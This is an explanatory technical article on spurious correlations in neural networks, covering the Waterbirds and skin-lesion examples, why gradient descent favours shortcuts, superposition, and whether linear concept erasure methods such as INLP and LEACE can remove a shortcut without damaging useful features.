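# Spurious correlations in neural networks: where they are stored and whether they can be cut out

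## Spurious correlations and what removing one would mean

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but has no real connection to that answer. For example, photographs mostly show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A model trained on them to tell the two animals apart can score well by using the color of the ground, but it will then tend to label a cow on sand as a camel. Bell and Wang (2024) retell this standard example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the same problem in medical software, where a pneumonia detector relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals and cancer detectors picked up a laboratory's staining patterns. The problem is also called "shortcut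 learning" or "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

After a network learns a spurious correlation, people naturally want to remove it without affecting the rest of what it has learned. Whether they can depends on how the network stores the correlation.

### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

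a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of σ replaces negative sums with zero. The output of σ, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the answer.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. ResNet18, a small image network common in this literature, has about 11 million of them. The parameters stay fixed from one image to the next, while the activations change. An engineer can therefore edit the parameters once, or instead alter the activations each time the network runs.

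Nobody sets these by hand. Training starts from random values, or from the values of an earlier network, and runs labeled examples through the calculation. A loss function L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are, where θ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent then works out, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts all of them a little in whatever way lowers the loss:

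θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

∇L(θ) is the list of those sensitivities, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples. The rule doesn't test whether a pattern makes sense, so if relying on the color of the ground lowers the loss, the network will learn to rely on it. Each step can adjust millions of parameters at once, so no designer chooses where a given pattern is stored.

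One more term is needed. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a list of d numbers, h(x), which is a point in a d-dimensional space. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of research on the internals of networks. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. If φ is a list of d weights, the sum

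φᵀh(x) = φ₁h₁(x) + … + φ_d h_d(x)

gives one number per input. A direction for "water in the background" would give a high number for lakes and a low one for forests, even if no single neuron did. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that networks represent concepts as directions as a useful approximation, with known exceptions, and not as a law.

In their field, "feature" often means such an internal direction, but in work on spurious correlations it usually means a property of the input.

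### Waterbirds

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer. A spurious feature tended to occur with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *DDB* (2025), a paper on balancing image datasets, gives the example of a model that sorts celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Hair color is the core feature, and gender is a spurious one because most of the blond people in the collection are women. "Spurious correlation" refers both to the link between the spurious feature and the answer in the data and to a model's reliance on that link.

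The usual test case is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either an ocean or lake or else a forest. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The shape of the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (XAI is short for explainable AI), give these counts for the training images:

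| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,518 | 185 |
| Waterbird | 55 | 1,037 |

Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but 85% of those with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background. The label y is therefore correlated with the spurious feature s, the background, which means that P(y | s) ≠ P(y). A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%.

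In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. An average over the whole test set can still hide low accuracy on some groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature. Le and colleagues took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. It reached an average accuracy of 0.83 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.46. The worst group was waterbirds on land, which had 55 training images.

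That 0.46 comes from a small network with plain training, and other setups do better. The four larger networks in the same study scored between 0.63 and 0.70, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 97% with methods designed for the problem. A network can score low even if it classified the rare training images correctly, because it can memorize a few dozen exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 until it classified every training image correctly, including those in rare groups, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was still only 60%.

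To find out what such a network has learned about birds, Le and colleagues varied the share of minority images (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) in a training set of fixed size. For each kind of bird, the test images showed the same individual birds on both backgrounds, so a gap in results between the two backgrounds comes from the background alone.

| Minority share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
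|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

In the bottom row, the training set had no minority images, so bird and background were equally good predictors. The network still classified 34% of the landbirds on water and 22% of the waterbirds on land correctly. Le and colleagues read this as a sign that it had learned core features too.

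If the network used only the background, it would treat a landbird on water like a waterbird on water. It labels 94% of waterbirds on water "waterbird", so it would get about 6% of landbirds on water right. The same reasoning gives about 1% for waterbirds on land. The actual accuracies are far higher, so the bird has some influence on the answer, though usually less than the background. It is less clear how much of this influence came from training on Waterbirds, because the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains plenty of birds.

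Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give stronger evidence in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their ResNet50, also pretrained on ImageNet and trained without minority images, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures. When they put the birds on a plain gray background, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds.

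They also tested networks without pretraining, using artificial images made of two stacked pictures. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom half, the core feature, was harder to classify. When the two halves matched perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. In two of the three versions of the task, a simple classifier trained on the network's last activations could still recover the core feature with high accuracy. The exception was the version with the hardest pictures, photographs of cars and trucks, in the bottom half. So a network that relies heavily on a spurious feature often, but not always, contains enough information about the core feature to classify correctly. When it does, removing the reliance would leave that useful information in place.

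Waterbirds also shows that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues had networks identify the background instead of the bird, the bird became the spurious feature. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and arises by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Bell and Wang point out that such a correlation can still be useful. The moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so moonlight predicts tides fairly well without causing them. Few of the machine learning papers they reviewed used a formal causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did harm.

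### Skin lesions and color patches

The second dataset in Le and colleagues, photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) labeled benign or malignant, has a correlation that nobody added deliberately. Some photographs show a colored patch, used for calibrating color, beside the lesion. In their training set the patch appears in 5,526 of the 11,840 benign images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones. Every training image with a patch is therefore labeled benign, though the patch has no bearing on whether a patient has cancer.

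To measure the effect, they inserted patches into test images of malignant lesions. Their ResNet18, whose average accuracy was 0.84, recognized 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one. Two vision transformers, which have a different architecture, recognized 16% and 12% of the malignant lesions with patches.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, had run a similar test on another network, VGG16. Inserting patches cut the share of malignant lesions that it caught from 0.886 to 0.191. They also painted over the patches in benign images with artificial skin, and the share of these images that the network correctly called benign fell from 0.999 to 0.788. It still classified most of them correctly without the patch, so this network too was using other information about the lesion.

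### Four conditions for surgical removal

Suppose a hospital wants this classifier to stop using the patch. If it has better data, it could train a new network. Surgical removal would instead mean editing the existing network to remove the correlation without changing anything else, which requires four things.

1. Someone can find the correlation. They have to notice it, and then identify the neurons, weights or directions that the model's reliance on it depends on. Noticing is easy in Waterbirds, where every background has a label. In practice, as Delzer and Bender warn, the test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, and average accuracy then looks fine. Where the neurons that respond to backgrounds and patches sit in an image classifier is a question for experiment.

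2. The cut is small. Switching off a few neurons or one direction would count. Changing half the parameters would be closer to retraining. Meeting the first condition does not guarantee this one: Barez and colleagues stress that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behavior, and still be unable to control the behavior reliably, partly because other mechanisms may contribute to it as well.

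3. Other abilities survive. A classifier that ignores patches but can no longer recognize a melanoma is no use. Some loss is possible even with a perfectly clean cut. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a network that predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, with a separate input stating whether the person wore earrings. Training without the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by about one point, from 82%. Accuracy rose for people who wore only one of the two and fell for people who wore both or neither.

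4. The correlation does not come back. An edited network may pass its tests on the day of the edit and relapse after further training, or on inputs that the tests did not cover. The risk is greatest for models whose owners keep training them, which is routine with language models, and these can pick up new correlations in the process.

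## The argument that learned correlations are spread out and bundled with useful abilities

A common argument holds that networks rarely meet these four conditions because of the way they store what they learn. It has three premises:

1. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together, and the training data carry no label that separates a cause of the right answer from something that merely accompanies it.
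2. The detectors for a spurious feature serve other purposes too. A water detector that misleads a bird classifier may also help to recognize boats.
3. Features share neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

If all this is true, a spurious correlation is spread over many parameters that also hold useful abilities. Cutting out enough of them to remove the correlation will also damage those abilities.

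The conclusion conflates two claims. A correlation is distributed if it is stored across many neurons or weights, no single one of which is necessary. It is entangled with something else if removing one damages the other. A correlation can have either property without the other. If a single neuron in the skin-lesion classifier responded to both colored patches and ragged edges, patches and edges would be entangled but not distributed. The reverse case, distributed but not entangled, matters more for removal and can be shown with a network of two neurons.

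### Origins in the 1980s

The idea that a memory need not be stored in one place comes from connectionism, a movement in psychology and computer science that modeled the mind as a network of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways such a network can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed one, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

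In a distributed memory, each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern has its own location. A pattern that is not currently active doesn't exist anywhere, but training has set connection strengths that let the network re-create it. A conventional computer, by contrast, keeps every item at an address and needs that address to retrieve it.

The network stores a new item without wiping out the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes all help the new pattern, so their effects add up. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel out, and the remaining effect is called interference. Hinton and colleagues noted that orthogonal patterns (those at right angles to each other) would prevent interference altogether.

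They saw a drawback, however, because overlap also lets a network generalize. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, so it also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training moves the knowledge to the part of the pattern that sets chimpanzees apart from other apes. By the same logic, deleting the fact about chimpanzees by changing the weights that store it would also change the network's prediction about gorillas.

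Removing a few units from such a network typically adds slight noise to many memories at once. Retraining the damaged network on some of those memories usually also restores part of the others, because they share weights. A deleted correlation might therefore return when the network is retrained, even on data that doesn't contain it.

In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues expected a large system to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. A correlation could therefore have a rough location, such as a layer, even if it can't be traced to a single neuron.

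### Why gradient descent takes up shortcuts

The premise about gradient descent is the easiest to check, because in simple cases mathematicians can write the gradient down. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built artificial data from lists of n numbers, each +1 or −1. In one version, the label is the product of c of these numbers, which is the core feature. The product of s other numbers is the spurious feature, and it agrees with the label except in a share ε of the examples. At the start of training, the pull of the gradient on the relevant inputs, compared with its pull on irrelevant ones, is

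core: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

spurious: (½ − ε)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

The two expressions have the same form, and neither includes a term for causation. With 5% exceptions, the spurious pull is 10% weaker than with a perfect correlation. Complexity matters far more. The size of ξ_k is roughly n^(−(k−1)/2), so adding two numbers to the core product divides its pull by about n. A simple shortcut with a few exceptions therefore has a much stronger pull than a complicated rule that is always right.

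In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved what happens during training in a similar case. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a network on small random batches of examples. Each input is a list of d numbers, again +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them to learn the rule. The third number equals the label in all but a fraction ε of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

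Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Early in training, each step increases a neuron's weight on the shortcut, w_sp, and the part of its weights that serves the XOR rule, w_sig, by about these amounts:

shortcut: η(|w_sp| + θ)

XOR rule: at most η(|w_sig| + θ/√d), ignoring logarithmic factors

Here η is again the learning rate, but θ is now the size of the starting weights. Both quantities can grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d. The network soon correctly classifies nearly all the examples where the shortcut works, with growing confidence. Those examples then have almost no loss and contribute almost none of the gradient that the XOR rule needs to grow.

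The theorem covers extreme correlations, in which ε shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases. Accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on examples where it fails. This happens even when there is enough training data for the same kind of network to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

By the end of the early phase, every neuron in this network relies mainly on the shortcut, so the correlation is about as distributed as it can be. But the shortcut reaches the neurons only through the weights on the third input. Setting those weights to zero would remove it completely, although the network would then have little else to base its predictions on. The proof therefore supports the claim that training favors shortcuts and can spread them widely, but it doesn't show that they are hard to separate from anything else the network learns.

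The outcome can differ when the share of exceptions is fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons. When exceptions were common enough, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank, but the shortcut never disappeared entirely. After about 500 steps, several neurons had learned the XOR rule, while others followed the shortcut. Their proof for this case covers only an idealized single neuron.

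A calculation from Qiu and colleagues helps to explain why a shortcut survives. Let γ_c and γ_s be the strength with which the network's output follows the core and the spurious feature. The average loss is then

L = −(1 − ε) log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − ε log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns the output into a probability. Suppose that ε is 5%. If the network has learned nothing about the core feature (γ_c = 0), the loss is lowest at γ_s = log 19, or about 2.9. If it follows the core feature very closely, the best γ_s is still about 1.5. So the shortcut keeps paying off slightly, and gradient descent has no reason to clear it away.

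The learned shortcut also slows learning of the core feature. Once the network makes the best possible use of the shortcut, the gradient toward the core feature falls to 4ε(1 − ε) of what it would be with no spurious correlation, where ε is the fraction of examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. If 5% of examples are exceptions, the gradient falls to 19%.

### Whether the two kinds of feature end up in the same neurons

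This leaves open whether networks mix core and spurious features together. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the best theoretical evidence that they can. They studied a network whose inputs contain core features and background features that are orthogonal to each other. They proved that the neurons learn the background features even though these are uncorrelated with the label.

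The cause lies in the way neurons switch on and off. By chance, each neuron starts with a slight leaning toward one of the two classes, and training strengthens this until it is active for nearly all examples of that class and almost none of the other. An inactive neuron passes on no gradient. Its weights therefore move toward whatever is present, on average, in the examples that activate it, and this includes their backgrounds. For a background feature of strength z, the push is proportional to

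E[(1 if the example is from the neuron's class, −1 if not) × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) × z]

Suppose the two classes are equally common, z averages 0.5 in both, and the neuron is active for 90% of its own class and 10% of the other. If we also treat its activity as independent of z, the push is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.2. In a linear network, neurons are always active and pass on gradient for every example. The two classes then cancel, so the push is 0.5 × (1 − 1) × 0.5 = 0. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks avoid the problem.

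With this mixing, the trained network has almost no loss when the backgrounds match those in training, but a large loss when they shift. For example, a neuron that receives 1 from core features and 0.5 from the background outputs 1.5. If the background contribution drops to −1.5, the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero, so the core information is lost too. No change to later layers can recover it from that neuron's output, so the core and background features are entangled.

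The evidence from full-sized networks is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues padded the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, with red pixels unrelated to the labels. Visualizations of what a trained ResNet's deeper layers responded to showed clear differences in color. The researchers also trained new networks to copy the activations of CLIP, a model that performs well on unfamiliar kinds of images. These networks did about as well as CLIP on familiar images, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Contamination would explain this, though other explanations are possible.

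Even though neurons mix core and background features in Zhang and colleagues' theory, the core features still span a subspace, a set of directions in which no background builds up. They suggest that restricting training to this subspace might solve the problem, but how to find it without already knowing which features are core remains an open question.

Qiu and colleagues found much less mixing. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on artificial data in which the spurious feature was a product of four numbers, the core feature was a product of ten, and 10% of examples were exceptions. The neurons separated into two groups. Almost all of those that learned the shortcut early continued to encode it, and the core feature emerged in the others. In a four-layer network, neurons in each group took input mainly from neurons of the same group in the layer below.

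Separating the groups made it possible to reduce the weight on spurious neurons to almost zero while keeping some weight on core neurons. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label, the average weight fell from 0.97 to 0.01 on spurious neurons and from 1.53 to 0.57 on core neurons.

Photographs are harder to analyze because no one can tell directly which input numbers belong to the bird. Qiu and colleagues therefore retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons that received a substantial weight each time. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and Domino, a set of stacked pairs of pictures.

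| Dataset | Neurons used for the core feature | Neurons used for the spurious feature | Neurons used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

Qiu and colleagues read the small overlaps as a sign of two separate subnetworks, but chance alone would produce overlaps of about the same size. In the Waterbirds network, 1,622 neurons counted as active before retraining. Two random draws of 135 and 72 neurons from those 1,622 would also share about six. For CelebA, the same calculation gives about 14, and they found 12. This supports only the weaker claim that the two features don't share the extra neurons one might expect if training had bundled them together.

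The counts also depend on a threshold, and a neuron that the retrained layer doesn't use may still carry information about either feature. The shared neurons did contribute to performance. Switching off the six in Waterbirds lowered the score for predicting the bird (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) from 0.834 to 0.779. In Domino, switching off the shared neurons lowered the corresponding score only from 0.804 to 0.800.

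The disagreement between the two studies may come from the data. Zhang and colleagues gave background features a positive average, so an active neuron always receives some background and its weights move toward it. In Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, each irrelevant number is −1 as often as +1, so its effect mostly cancels out. They also put the core and spurious features in separate inputs, and they acknowledge that real data may not be separated this way. They did not prove that the two groups of neurons remain separate. Photographs are probably more like Zhang and colleagues' data, since every bird appears against some background.

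### Superposition: more features than dimensions

The remaining premise is that features share neurons. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

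A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do this. They trained one to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

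Rarity matters because two features interfere only when both are present. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy models to real networks.

The smallest symmetrical example has three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use it to store the colors red, green and blue. Here, suppose instead that a tiny skin-lesion classifier stores a colored patch, a ragged edge and uneven pigment as three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

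patch: p = (1, 0)

edge: e = (−1/2, √3/2)

pigment: g = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two directions, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up, is −1/2. To read a feature from the activations h, the network takes the inner product of h with the feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the edge is present, h = e and the inner products are −1/2 for the patch, 1 for the edge and −1/2 for the pigment. Replacing negatives with zero gives the correct readings of 0, 1 and 0. If edge and pigment are both present, h = e + g = (−1, 0), and the readings are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which are weaker but still correct. If all three features are present, h = (0, 0) and all three readings are 0, so the scheme works only while features are sparse.

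Now remove the patch. The standard method is projection, which subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along p:

h′ = h − (pᵀh)p

This sets the first coordinate to zero, so the other two directions become

e′ = (0, √3/2)

g′ = (0, −√3/2)

Removing the patch direction reduces the squared length of each of the other two vectors from 1 to 3/4 and leaves them pointing in opposite directions. A lesion with both a ragged edge and uneven pigment now gives e′ + g′ = (0, 0), the same as a lesion with neither. The classifier could distinguish these two cases before the cut, but it no longer can.

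Two dimensions make this look worse than it would be in a wide layer. In general, removing one direction costs another the square of their inner product, if both have length 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a known lower limit on the largest overlap among n such directions in d dimensions:

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions must be at least 1/2 for three directions in two dimensions, and at least about 0.042 for 5,120 directions in 512 dimensions. If the 5,120 directions were spread out as evenly as this limit allows, removing one would reduce the squared length of each of the others by only about 0.2%. When n features are assigned well-spread directions in d dimensions, a simple readout can provably recover which features are present, with high probability, as long as no more than about d/log n are present at once.

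Superposition entangles features, but cutting out one feature can do very little damage to the others. The damage depends on how close that feature lies to the ones worth keeping, and is smallest when features are spread evenly. Networks that generalize in the way Hinton and colleagues described would place similar things close together, so cutting out a spurious feature would do the most damage to the features near it.

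### Distributed without being entangled

Suppose a bird classifier has only two neurons and two features. The core direction, for the bird, is c = (1, 1)/√2, and the spurious direction, for the background, is s = (1, −1)/√2. Both features use both neurons equally, so each feature is fully distributed and each neuron is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, though it says superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons.

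Suppose that an image contains the core feature with strength a and the spurious one with strength b. The activations are then

h = ac + bs = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

The inner product of c and s is zero, so cᵀh gives back exactly a and sᵀh exactly b. An engineer who wants to remove the background can switch off a neuron or project out the direction s:

| Edit | Reading for the bird, cᵀh | Reading for the background, sᵀh |
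|---|---|---|
| None | a | b |
| Switch off the first neuron | (a − b)/2 | (b − a)/2 |
| Switch off the second neuron | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Project out s | a | 0 |

Switching off either neuron halves each feature's contribution to its own reading and adds half of each feature to the other's reading, so the bird partly registers as background. Projecting out the background direction removes the background completely and leaves the bird unchanged. An engineer who tried only switching off single neurons would wrongly conclude that the two features could not be separated.

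The features look mixed only because the neurons are the wrong axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how the connectionist idea relates to superposition, calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", since rotation leaves the underlying geometry unchanged. In real layers, however, a function such as replacing negatives with zero is applied to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues explain that this makes the neurons' axes special, so features are more likely to line up with them, though this isn't guaranteed.

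Olah divides the more interesting cases of distributed representation into composition and superposition. In a compositional code, a network represents a green square by activating "green" and "square" together. The object is spread over several units, but deleting "green" would leave every shape intact. In the densest kind of superposition, four neurons with two states each can label 16 combinations of color and shape. Usually no weighted sum of those neurons picks out a color, so there is no single "green" direction to remove.

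Distributed storage alone therefore doesn't prevent clean removal, but entanglement does, to the extent that the core and spurious directions overlap. If their inner product is r, projecting out the spurious direction leaves the core with 1 − r² of its squared length, which is all of it when r = 0, three quarters when r = 1/2 and 19% when r = 0.9. When a neuron has already combined the two features and replaced a negative sum with zero, as in feature contamination, the core feature may be lost before the projection is applied.

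Even in the clean case, someone has to know the direction s, which switching off single neurons would not reveal directly. Erasing a feature can also remove information about a useful feature that usually occurs with it, however neatly the network stores the two. The amount of entanglement in trained networks has to be measured, and researchers were still disputing it for the neurons of language models in 2026.

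## Choosing what to remove: the feature, or the model's reliance on it

Removing the background from a bird classifier can mean three things. An engineer might delete the network's information about the background, so that its activations no longer reveal whether a picture shows water or land. They might leave that information alone but stop the network from using it to identify the bird. Or they might remove only the link that training on Waterbirds created between backgrounds and labels, and leave intact whatever the network could already do with backgrounds. Each target has its own test:

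| Target | Test of success |
|---|---|
| Information about the background | No new classifier trained on the activations can tell water from land among birds of the same kind |
| Use of that information | Swapping the background behind the same bird doesn't change the answer |
| Link created by training | Swapping the background changes the answer no more than it would have without the correlated training, and the network still recognizes backgrounds as well as before |

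A classifier like the one in the first row is called a probe. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue for the third target because a model may need the feature for legitimate purposes. They pursue this target by projecting the training gradients.

A network can hold information that it doesn't use. When Qiu and colleagues retrained a network's last layer, the weight on the spurious neurons fell almost to zero, but those neurons still encoded the shortcut. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects, and finds that the information probes can decode differs from the information the model uses. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. Replacing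 them in the middle layers did change answers, even though probes could read little of the count from them there.

Such mismatches may be fairly common. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) covers 945 combinations of a signal feature, a dataset and a model trained on brain recordings. In 68.6% of them, probes found the feature and erasing it showed that the model used it. In another 21.1%, probes found the feature but the erasure test didn't establish that the model used it. Such a test is reliable only if the erasure removes the whole property and spares unrelated information, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses. The same requirement applies to switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features).

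### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure is meant to remove the feature. It changes the activations so that a probe can no longer detect some attribute, such as an image's background. Most methods are designed only for linear probes, which predict from a weighted sum of the activations.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

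1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the activations h. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Project that direction out: h ← h − (wᵀh)w / ‖w‖².
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of removal to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the vectors still contained information that the linear probe could not detect.

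Many of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, gave comparable protection and disturbed the other words less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved what a linear eraser has to achieve. If z is the attribute, the condition is

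Cov(h, z) = 0

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If a yes-or-no attribute has zero covariance with every neuron, each neuron has the same average activation whether the attribute is present or absent. Any weighted sum of neurons then also has the same average in both groups, so no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any of the usual (convex) loss functions.

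Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. Let v = Cov(h, z), let μ be the average of h, and let Σ be the matrix of covariances between neurons. For a yes-or-no attribute the formula comes down to

h′ = h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

The fraction is a single number for each input, and LEACE multiplies v by that number and subtracts the result. This takes one step and removes one dimension. To erase part of speech, an attribute with 18 values, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a language model's activations. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and still hadn't finished.

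Belrose and colleagues also erased linear information about gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap in how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the representations without this linear information, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Erasing the information therefore didn't guarantee equal treatment.

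Erasure can also improve a model. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a search for matching summaries of Swiss court cases in different languages. Erasing the language from the document vectors improved the search in every setting except one that was already perfect. Because matching summaries are in different languages, language is a poor guide to which case a summary describes, and erasing it removed little useful information. Spurious correlations are harder to erase without losing useful information because the attribute does predict the label.

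### What erasure costs when two features agree 95% of the time

Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Both are balanced, and they agree in 95% of pictures. Each has variance 1, so their correlation is the average of their product:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

Now take a network with two neurons, one for the bird and one for the background, so that h = (c, s). The features are neither distributed nor entangled, and an engineer who knew this could just switch off the second neuron. LEACE instead works from the covariances with the background, which are v = (0.9, 1). The formula gives

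h′ = (c − 0.9s, 0)

The second neuron is now silent, but the first has changed as well, because LEACE has subtracted everything about the bird that can be linearly predicted from the background. The variance left in the first neuron is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19% of what it was.

| Picture | Share of data | First neuron before | First neuron after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 1 | 0.1 |
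| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1 | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −1 | −0.1 |

The signs are still right, so a noiseless classifier would still label every bird correctly. But erasure has shrunk the gap between the two common groups from 2 to 0.2. If the neuron also carried random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would rank a random waterbird on water above a random landbird on land 92% of the time before erasure, but only 56% of the time after.

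The erasure also makes the first neuron depend on the background. Swapping water for land behind a waterbird previously had no effect on this neuron, but now moves it from 0.1 to 1.9. A classifier that used only this neuron, and so ignored the background, would start to respond to the background after the erasure. Information about the background also remains, because the four groups have four different values and a nonlinear probe could tell them apart.

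All this damage comes from the data used to fit the eraser. If the engineer fits it on a sample in which all four groups are equally common, bird and background are uncorrelated, so v = (0, 1) and h′ = (c, 0), and the erasure does no damage. A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a network has entangled two features.

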